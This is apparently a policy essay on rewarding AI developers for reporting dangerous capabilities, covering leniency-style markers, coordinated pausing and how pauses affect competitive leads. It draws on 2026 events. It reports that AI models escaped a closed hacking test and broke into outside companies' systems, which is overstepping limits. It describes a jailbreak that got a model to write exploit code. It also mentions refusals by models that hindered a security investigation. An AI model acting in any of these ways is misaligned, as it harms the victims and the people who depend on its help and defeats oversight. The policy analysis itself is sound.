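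General capability is an imperfect guide to any particular danger, but for hacking there is better evidence from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. AISI also calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks doubles about every 4.2 months. If a rival follows the same 4.7-month trend seven weeks behind the leader, it can complete tasks about 79% as long as the leader can. At four months behind, it can complete tasks about 55% as long, and at seven months, about 36%. A close rival would therefore reach a threshold in task length within weeks of the leader, while a distant one would take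 most of a year.

The closest thing to a direct test came in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*), and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* had described GPT-5.5 as a match for Mythos. AISI's results mostly support this, since both models went well beyond its earlier trend. But the newer of two Mythos versions did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's hardest tests, which simulate attacks on small company networks. It completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete an attack on a second network, which all the others had failed.

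Sixteen days is a very short gap, but it is the time between an announcement and a release, and neither date shows when a company first saw the capability in its own tests. One pair of models is also weak evidence about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Still, the gap and the Epoch figures together suggest that a leading developer should often expect an American rival to reach the same capability within a few months.

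This doesn't make *r* large. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of reaching the capability within three months, an 80% chance of then testing for it and recognising it, and a 40% chance of reporting what it finds. Then *r* is about 26%, and the reward must still be about 45. If the rival were certain to reach the capability, the reward would fall only to about 41, whereas if it were instead 90% likely to report, the reward would fall to about 25. The speed of the technology, which Epoch and AISI can measure, matters less here than rivals' willingness to report, for which no comparable figures exist.

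A persistent leader would be a worse problem. If one company reaches every dangerous capability half a year before anyone else, it can claim the reward whenever it likes. As the only company with anything to report, it could also make the authority pay close to the full cost of the restrictions. OpenAI's lead in 2024 and 2025 suggests that this can happen for a while. Secrecy offers some protection. Companies keep newer models in-house, so the company at the top of the public rankings cannot be sure that a rival isn't testing something better, which gives it some reason to report quickly.

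### Who counts as first?

The authority can reward the first report of a capability only if it can tell whether two developers have found the same one. When O'Brien and colleagues interviewed experts for their proposal, one of the points the experts agreed on most strongly was that existing definitions were too vague. The definition they had to work with came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, and covered models that might do things like "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" to making weapons. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vagueness can lead companies to report too much if they fear liability, or too little if they are unsure whether legal protection covers them. If the first report also earned a reward, vague definitions would lead to lawsuits over who should receive it.

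A usable threshold would have to specify the tasks, the success rate, the tools and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). For example, it could be 80% success on eight-hour hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens each. AISI normally allows a model that many tokens per task, but it allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Without a set limit, two developers with identical models could therefore get different results because one allowed more tokens.

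Precise thresholds go out of date, however. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's standard set, which can no longer measure them properly. Officials also cannot list every danger in advance, so an authority would need an open category for capabilities it had not defined, with experts to decide whether a finding was new. Most disputes would arise in this category.

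To get a marker, a developer could name the model and the threshold it seems to have reached, and submit the early results that suggest this. The developer would then have until a deadline to finish the full evaluation, which may take weeks.

In antitrust, the conduct has usually happened by the time a cartel member asks for a marker, but an AI model may still be in training. A developer could claim a marker on an early sign of a dangerous capability and then train the model until it had that capability. To prevent this, the marker should apply to one saved version of the model, and officials should keep that version's digital fingerprint to check which one the developer tested. Versions can differ in capability, as when AISI tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview and then a later one, and only the later one completed both simulated networks. The developer should also hold back the model's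 release while the marker is open, so that the marker doesn't allow it to sell a dangerous model before the paperwork is finished.

Markers can also leak information. A cartel member that asks for a marker and hears that another firm has it learns only that a partner has confessed, but a developer that gets the same answer about a biological-weapons threshold learns that a rival's model has probably reached it. Officials could accept sealed, dated applications and keep their order secret until the first deadline passed. Requiring each applicant to submit its own test results would discourage companies from applying just to find out who was ahead.

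Ties will be common if rivals are only weeks apart. Giving the full reward to everyone who reports within, say, 30 days of the first report would remove the race to be first, though it seems fair. A developer could wait and, if a rival reported, file its own finding within the 30 days and still collect *b*. Waiting would be worth *r*(*b* − *c*) and reporting at once *b* − *c*, so reporting at once would pay only if *b* exceeded *c*. With restrictions costing 60, the reward would have to exceed 60 even if a rival were 75% likely to report, when 15 would have been enough without the 30-day rule. Officials should therefore treat two reports as tied only if the second developer filed before it could have known about the first. Splitting the reward between them gives each the same average gain as tossing a coin for it, and removes the advantage of filing an unfinished test an hour earlier.

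An outside evaluator, rather than the developer, may make the discovery. O'Brien and colleagues use "finders" to include developers, the evaluators they hire, independent researchers and government testers. If a developer promptly passes on what its hired evaluator discovers, the discovery should count as the developer's own. Otherwise the reward would discourage developers from hiring evaluators. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that there is no clear way to settle a disagreement between a company and its evaluator about how serious a finding is, so the evaluator should be able to send its own view to the authority.

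If a government tester or an unconnected researcher finds a dangerous capability first, the developer should lose its claim to the reward, much as an American cartel member loses Type A leniency when someone else tips off the authorities. This rule would give developers a reason to look early, but also a reason to keep outsiders away from unreleased models, so it would work best where developers are required to give access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. Under a law like that, officials might make many of the discoveries themselves, and a reward would be less useful.

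Developers could also save up findings. Under the inequality, reporting becomes worthwhile once *r* rises above 1 − *b*/*c*, which is 67% with a reward of 20 and restrictions costing 60. A developer that is well ahead would keep its finding until it thought a rival was about two-thirds likely to report, and then rush to be first. The authority would be paying for news that it was probably about to get for nothing. To avoid this, the reward could shrink with the age of the finding, for instance from its full value in the first two weeks after a positive test to nothing after three months. Auditors would need dated test records to enforce this. A developer could respond by testing later, so the authority would also have to fix the test dates. O'Brien and colleagues found that nobody who reported dangerous capabilities had a specified deadline.

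A developer could also do the opposite and split one finding into several. A single improvement in hacking might let a model find more flaws, write better attacks and move further through a network, and the developer could claim a reward for each. Giving one reward per doubling in task length would not solve this, because at AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, there would be two or three rewards a year for hacking alone. It might be better to count findings as one if the same restriction would deal with them all. Developers would then gain little by splitting their results, but would still have a reason to report a separate danger that needed a further restriction.

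## What happened to the developers that disclosed first in 2026?

In 2026, two American developers announced alarming news about their own models' hacking ability before any rival did. No authority had promised either a reward, so their experience gives a rough idea of what a first reporter faces without one.

### Anthropic's announcement and the June suspension

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before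 attackers used them. It also offered up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to put the model on general sale. In effect, Anthropic had reported a capability finding and restricted its own sales, while its rivals remained free to sell their models.

The Defense Department had already designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos made officials more interested in dealing with Anthropic. Nine days after the announcement, they were discussing how to use the model inside the federal government despite the designation, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By the end of April, the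 White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the designation, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

But the White House also opposed Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, over security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In early June, Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations.

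On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

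Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later traced the order to a report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's launch partners. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

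Other explanations circulated. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of recklessness in releasing Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### How the limits reached OpenAI

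On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. In *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, Axios could not establish why OpenAI was free to release the model. Axios also mentioned reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the June order.

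The two products' situations were more alike than this suggests. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5-Cyber was available only to verified defenders and that a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had helped test it before release. But Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so advance cooperation does not explain the difference. The clearest contrast was in foreign access. OpenAI had recently agreed to provide access in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, while Anthropic could not let any foreigner use its model. Even the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, only two points below Mythos 5. CyberGym may understate the gap between the companies, though, because an earlier Mythos had led GPT-5.5 by more in the UK government's simulated network attacks.

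OpenAI remained unrestricted for only a few more days. On 25 June, news broke that the administration had asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI launched the model the next day to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepted the limit as a short-term step but objected to making it the default.

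Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

By July, the two companies were in a similar position. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that both would need government approval for the partners they gave access to their cyber models, although a White House official described participation as voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had already provided for voluntary government review of powerful models for up to 30 days before launch. According to Fortune (2026), the administration announced in August that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it did not publish the text.

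Officials therefore ended up restricting the two companies almost equally, but they improvised the restrictions, and Anthropic's came first and did more damage. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and could plan around the limit. It also had no existing GPT-5.6 customers, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product it had already deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### What Anthropic lost

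Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. The first American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 had waited two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its foreign partners. Some customers had to stop partway through using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes former White House cyber official Camille Stewart Gloster, who feared that defenders would lose some of the little time they had to prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

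Fable 5 was also slightly less useful when it returned. Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, help from its technical staff and significant computing power for government testing. It might have provided much of this anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

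It is unknown how much revenue the suspension cost. Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter noting that shares in a Chinese AI laboratory under American trade restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension. This suggests investors expected customers to switch, but a share price can rise for other reasons and does not show how many customers left. Use of Chinese models was rising on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, but Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* linked the rise to customers trying to cut costs. DW considered the order a potentially major setback to Anthropic's plans to go public later in the year.

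Out of caution, Anthropic kept its best model off the general market for much longer than the government did. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 for nearly seven of them. It is hard to tell how much revenue Anthropic lost by waiting. If the White House was right to worry about computing capacity, the company could not have served many more customers anyway. It also planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free usage ran out, four to five times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sales to a few large organisations at those prices may have recovered some of the lost revenue.

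### What Anthropic gained

The announcement got a blacklisted company back into talks with the White House within days. The announcement didn't protect the company in June, but it probably gave officials a reason to settle the dispute quickly, because parts of the government wanted the model for themselves.

Anthropic also gained customers willing to speak up for it. Two days after the suspension, more than 100 executives and security specialists, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration asking it to reverse the decision. Google is one of Anthropic's main rivals, but it was also a launch partner and was using the model to find flaws in its own software. A developer that shares a dangerous capability with defenders, rather than hiding it, gives them a stake in the developer's survival.

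Its prominence also grew. Access to Mythos was a major subject at the G7 summit in June, according to Axios, which said that OpenAI released a comparable model with much less fanfare and political resistance. Such publicity is a mixed benefit to the first developer to report a capability, because customers associate the capability with that company, and so do officials who worry about it.

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, between the announcement and the suspension. The announcement may have raised the valuation by showing how capable Anthropic's models were, but so many other things affect the value of a fast-growing company that the figure is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure.

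### Why the case can't isolate the effect of disclosure

Anthropic lost access to its own products 66 days after it disclosed a dangerous capability, but the disclosure may not have caused the loss. The order came three days after the commercial launch of Fable 5, and Anthropic understood the concern behind it to be that product's safeguards. A developer that had disclosed nothing in April might have received the same order after releasing the same product in June, and Anthropic might not have received one if it had disclosed the capability but never released Fable 5.

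Anthropic's relations with the government are another possible cause. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the suspension and agreed to the limit they wanted. Regardless of what Anthropic had announced in April, officials might have treated it more harshly because of its conduct in June or its refusal months earlier to meet the Pentagon's terms.

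Measuring the effect of disclosure would require comparing Anthropic with a company that had the same model, political standing and launch date but said nothing about its model's abilities. OpenAI is the nearest comparison, but it differed from Anthropic in all three respects, and it also discussed its models' hacking ability.

The announcement probably did affect the restrictions indirectly. Axios credits it with pushing an administration that had been hostile to AI regulation into acting as a gatekeeper. The description of GPT-5.6 as "Mythos-like" also suggests that officials were judging other developers' models against Anthropic's. If so, Anthropic's disclosure helped bring about limits on its main rival, though Anthropic still faced stricter ones first.

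Other developers may believe that the disclosure led to the suspension, even if the two were unrelated, and that belief would weaken their incentive to disclose. A lawyer specialising in cyber issues, who spoke to Bloomberg Government anonymously, asked why a developer would cooperate with government testing if inaccurate results could lead to such drastic action. That fear was reasonable in June, but both Anthropic and OpenAI made further damaging disclosures that summer, so the suspension evidently did not deter them.

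### OpenAI's disclosure in July

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that some of its models had left a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was reporting an incident, whereas Anthropic's April announcement concerned what a model could do. OpenAI also had less choice about whether to disclose, because Hugging Face already knew that somebody had attacked it. According to the letter from Senator Schiff's office, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because refusals by American models hindered its work.

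OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in which the company acknowledges "great cost and delays" to research. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay to research may well have cost more, but OpenAI gave no figure.

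OpenAI had a second reason for the pause. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. This announcement is a closer example of the kind of report a reward would try to encourage, because Astra was unreleased and had not yet caused any reported harm. But OpenAI attributes its slowdown to both the incident and the Astra finding, so it is impossible to say how much either alone would have slowed the company.

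OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic discover incidents of its own. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for signs of similar behaviour. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and it published them a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had reached had not noticed anything, so without OpenAI's disclosure the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report and urged other laboratories to check their own records.

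However, stopping some tests is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training. Gizmodo (2026) criticised the leading laboratories for talking about a coordinated slowdown while continuing to train and release models. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share security tools, partly because of Hugging Face's trouble with American models, according to Platformer. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind called for a dedicated body to oversee frontier AI.

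The federal government reacted more mildly to models that had broken into companies than it had to Fable 5, which had a disputed weakness in its safeguards. A White House official said that the president's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to a report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. When reporters asked Trump about controls the following week, he said he didn't want to restrict the companies, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*. However, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed a law that would let officials order developers to shut down dangerous models.

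State officials were much tougher on OpenAI. Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states demanding an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In their letter, the state attorneys general (2026) warned that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve its records. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. In Congress, Greg Casar and 28 other members demanded more information and complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026).

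The attorneys general based their warning on already public facts, some of which OpenAI had supplied. Kolt and colleagues had this legal exposure in mind when they proposed protecting developers from liability arising from their reports. Such protection would have only partly helped OpenAI, because the states objected both to the break-in and to how little OpenAI had disclosed about it.

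## If all rivals are restricted equally, does the reporter keep its lead?

In June 2026, American officials restricted Anthropic's models about two weeks before they restricted OpenAI's next model, and nobody had promised either company equal treatment. With a rule written in advance, a first reporter could be sure that its rivals would have to stop too. Whether this protects the reporter's lead depends on when each company stops and when it may start again.

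### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a five-step scheme for stopping several developers at once. It begins with evaluations for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails them, its developer stops training it, delays its release, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and holds back related research papers so that others can't copy the capability. Other developers then learn of the finding and do the same with their similar models. During the pause, the developer that made the finding locks its model down, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when developers reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

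The scheme comes in four versions, which put different people in charge:

| Version | Who tells the rivals | Who pauses | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Whoever publishes the test results | Any developer that yields to public pressure | Each developer for itself |
| **Pausing agreement** | The developer that made the finding | Every developer that signed the contract | The developers together |
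| **Mutual auditor** | An auditor that tests all their models | Every developer that hired the auditor | The auditor |
| **Pausing requirements** | A regulator | Every developer that the law covers | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Only public pressure and whistleblowers hold developers to a voluntary pause. A contract adds penalties, but a developer could decide that continuing development is worth the fine, and antitrust law may forbid competitors to make such a contract. Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both effective and achievable, and they want pauses to become a legal duty eventually. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are discovered. The survey statement did not specify whether a laboratory should pause because of somebody else's finding.

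### What a pause does to a lead

Suppose that developer A is *L* months ahead of developer B, so B reaches any given level of capability *L* months after A. If A pauses for *TA* months and B for *TB* months, each reaches the next level that much later than it otherwise would. A's lead afterwards is

*L* + *TB* − *TA*.

The formula assumes that both companies work at the same speed and make no progress while paused. Let A lead by four months and let its pause last six. Four possible rules then give these results:

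| Rule | A's pause | B's pause | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lone pause:** only A pauses | 6 months | 0 months | 4 + 0 − 6 = −2 months |
| **Common restart:** each pauses on reaching the threshold, and all resume together | 6 months | 2 months | 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 months |
| **Joint pause:** everyone pauses at once | 6 months | 6 months | 4 + 6 − 6 = 4 months |
| **Separate pauses:** each pauses for six months from reaching the threshold | 6 months | 6 months | 4 + 6 − 6 = 4 months |

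If only A pauses, B ends up two months ahead. With the common restart, A loses its whole lead, even though both companies face the same threshold and restart date. B keeps working for the first four months of A's pause, pauses for the last two, and restarts level with A. Any pause longer than the lead has the same effect. With a three-month pause, B would not reach the threshold before the restart, so it would not have to stop, and A would keep one month of its lead. Alaga and Schuett mention that a company that is behind might want to trigger a pause for this reason.

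The proposed scheme requires rivals to pause work on "similar" models but doesn't define "similar", which could refer to architecture, size, training data or computing power. Depending on the definition, the scheme could work as a joint pause or a common restart. If B's current model counts as similar to A's, B pauses immediately and A keeps its four-month lead. If B's model counts only once it reaches the threshold, B can work for four more months before pausing. If a single auditor or regulator then lets everyone resume on the same day, A loses its lead.

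In the voluntary version, each developer chooses its own restart date, and Alaga and Schuett expect rivals to want to resume before the reporter does. If B left a joint pause after three months and A stayed for six, A's four-month lead would shrink to one month (4 + 3 − 6 = 1).

A joint pause and separate pauses leave A with the same lead. Under separate pauses, B can keep working until it has a dangerous capability of its own, but the authority must rely on B to test its model properly and admit that it has crossed the threshold. If B tests weakly or keeps quiet, it never pauses, and A ends up two months behind, just as it would if it had paused alone.

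Officials can impose a joint pause without evidence about B's model. But B will reach the threshold four months after the joint pause ends, and officials have to decide what happens then. If B must pause for another six months while A carries on, B will have paused for 12 months in total and A for 6, so A's lead grows from 4 months to 10. That would be a very large reward for reporting first, and B would have good reason to call it unfair.

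### Sharing the safety fix

A's six months of work may produce a safeguard that also works on B's model, and everyone would be safer if A shared it. Under separate pauses, however, A's lead shrinks by a month for every month the safeguard takes off B's pause. If it cuts B's pause from six months to two, A's lead falls to 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 months. A would therefore do better to keep the safeguard secret.

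The authority could make B pause for the full six months even if it had a working fix. That would protect A's lead, but officials would struggle to justify keeping a model idle once it was safe. Under a joint pause, a shared fix can let both companies resume sooner, and A's lead stays at four months. A might still prefer secrecy if B would otherwise have to pause a second time, since that would extend A's lead to ten months.

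Alaga and Schuett expect their scheme to encourage sharing, because a developer that wants to avoid pauses needs its rivals' models, as well as its own, to pass their evaluations. This is true if B's failure would stop A too. A second joint pause would leave A's lead unchanged but delay A by another six months, and A could prevent that by giving B the fix. Under separate pauses, B's failure wouldn't delay A, so A would no longer have this reason to share.

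### Restricting only the leader

A simpler approach is to restrict each company only when it reaches the threshold. The leader then has to stop until it can show that it understands its model well enough to continue. If it succeeds, it keeps its lead. If it fails, its rivals catch up and have to stop at the same point. This is safe as long as the threshold is below the level at which models become dangerous. It also means that no authority has to stop a company whose models are harmless.

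The argument is reasonable on safety grounds, but it gives the leader little reason to report. If A needs six months to find a fix and B can use it immediately, the result is the common restart, and A loses its lead. If B never runs the test, the result is the lone pause. A's lead depends on B stopping at the same point for as long as A did, as separate pauses would require by law.

The approach also suits some dangers better than others. A company whose model is good at hacking can keep it secure while other companies continue their work. But if the concern is that models could copy themselves or build better AI without supervision, having several companies within a few months of that capability is dangerous, even if each would stop on reaching it.

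Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more cautious kind of lone pause. A company would stop training frontier models, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody followed its example. This limits the loss, because if A waits two months for B and then gives up, its lead falls to two months and it never drops behind. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing anyone, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence. The plan also fits a voluntary slowdown better than a triggered restriction, because a developer that resumed when its rivals didn't stop would do so with the danger from the capability still unresolved.

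### Companies that have nothing dangerous

A joint pause also stops companies whose models are harmless, and they will object that they are losing money because of another company's discovery. Alaga and Schuett reply that similar models tend to develop similar capabilities, so a rival that carried on would probably develop the same dangerous capability a little later. They also want a high threshold for pausing, so that pauses are rare, because each one could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue.

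This reply works for B, which is only four months from the threshold, but not for a company ten months away. That company could work through a six-month pause and still be four months short of the threshold at the end, so stopping it prevents no danger during the pause.

The authority could therefore exempt any company more than six months behind, but near the cut-off this would let a weaker company overtake a stronger one. A rival seven months behind A would be exempt and would finish one month behind, while a rival five months behind would have to pause and would finish five months behind. Separate pauses avoid this problem, but they rely on each company's own tests. A compromise would be to let every company continue up to the threshold but have outside evaluators check for the capability that A reported.

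### Developers outside the rule

An American rule would not bind a Chinese developer. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. If China closed the gap at a steady rate, a six-month pause would use up about half the lead. The simple formula would give a larger loss, because in it a follower keeps its speed when the leader stops.

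Alaga and Schuett argued in 2023 that the worry about China was exaggerated because pauses would be too short for China to catch up, export controls limited its supply of chips, and Chinese companies were wary of building frontier language models for fear of their government. The third reason has held up poorly, since Chinese models trail American ones by an average of only seven months in Epoch AI's index.

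In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which a pause would not remove. The United States could speed up again later because more computing power lets it run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If three American companies split the American total equally, each would have only three times as much as a pooled Chinese effort.

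Another argument for slowing down is security. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies cannot yet keep determined governments out of their systems, so a more capable model may just give those governments something more valuable to steal. A pause used to improve security could leave the United States further ahead than a race would.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to slow down but rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his argument that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A worldwide agreement would address foreign competition more directly. Anthropic has called for a coordinated global pause or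 slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, but such an agreement takes much longer to arrange than a domestic rule.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a more immediate problem. They trail the leading models by an average of four months, so an open-weight developer outside the rule could be two months ahead of A by the end of a six-month pause. A domestic rule could cover American open-weight developers, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Alaga and Schuett conclude that participants should not release the weights of frontier models.

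This kind of leakage hurts both A and B and doesn't necessarily change which is ahead. But it makes a report more expensive for both, because customers who can't get a new model from either may find one elsewhere.

### Research, computing and news during a pause

Alaga and Schuett are sure that developers should stop publishing related research during a pause, but less sure that they should stop the research itself. If research continues, developers can collect improvements during the pause and apply them all when training resumes. Capabilities might then jump suddenly, even though the pause was meant to improve safety.

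A recent delay at Anthropic suggests that a halt in training may achieve little by itself. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if research continues, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. He thinks this slightly understates the effect. A longer halt would presumably do more, since researchers eventually need new models to work with.

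A joint pause may not preserve the reporter's lead, because research may continue faster at one company than at another. Suppose A, the reporter, is four months ahead of B, and during a six-month pause A keeps up half its normal rate of progress and B a quarter. A makes three months' progress and B one and a half, so A's lead grows to 5.5 months. If the rates are reversed, the lead shrinks to 2.5 months. A has most of the safety work to do, which might slow it down, but safety research sometimes improves capabilities as well. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power that developers can use for safety work during a pause, and capping any gain in capability.

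The AI Futures Project would regulate computing power directly. Companies might have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the results of that research. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would have to publish it, so its competitors would benefit too without using any of their own computing power. If companies had to use all their computing power to serve customers, the rule would amount to a pause.

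Such a rule also lets companies keep using computers that a pause would leave idle. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate this with a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its computing to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing across the industry from January 2027 would delay a period of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year.

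A pause would still cost some companies more than others. Suppose that A, the reporter, and B, a rival, each spend $500 million a month on computing for training, and that A can resell 80% of it to customers at cost while B can resell only 30%. Over six months, A loses $600 million and B loses $2.1 billion, so the pause favours A. But A may have trouble attracting customers if it has just had to withdraw its best model. The AI Futures Project points out that limits on computing at least apply to all frontier companies by the same measure, whereas a government could use judgments about risk to punish a company it disliked.

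News of the finding can also shrink A's lead. An order to pause has to describe the capability well enough for B to know which models to stop, so B also learns that the capability is within reach. If that knowledge saves B a month of exploring the wrong ideas, A's lead after a joint pause is three months instead of four. Holding back research papers reduces this loss but can't eliminate it. If only A paused, it would lose more of its lead, because B could act on the news immediately.

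### A 60- to 90-day wait for new models

One of the five principles for AI legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would limit how quickly AI can help improve itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait. This resembles separate pauses for each developer, because a new model would start the clock only for the company that trained it, though the wait would not depend on finding a dangerous capability.

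If every developer waits two months after each new model, a four-month lead remains four months. That may change if the law requires the wait only for more capable models but doesn't make clear what they are compared with. Everyone has to wait if a model is compared with the developer's own previous one, but only the leader has to wait if it is compared with the best model in the world.

Anthropic's own commitment shows that this is a real possibility. The company has promised not to use a new model for capability research for the first 14 days after training it. The promise covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A law with the same wording would let B skip the wait while it stayed behind.

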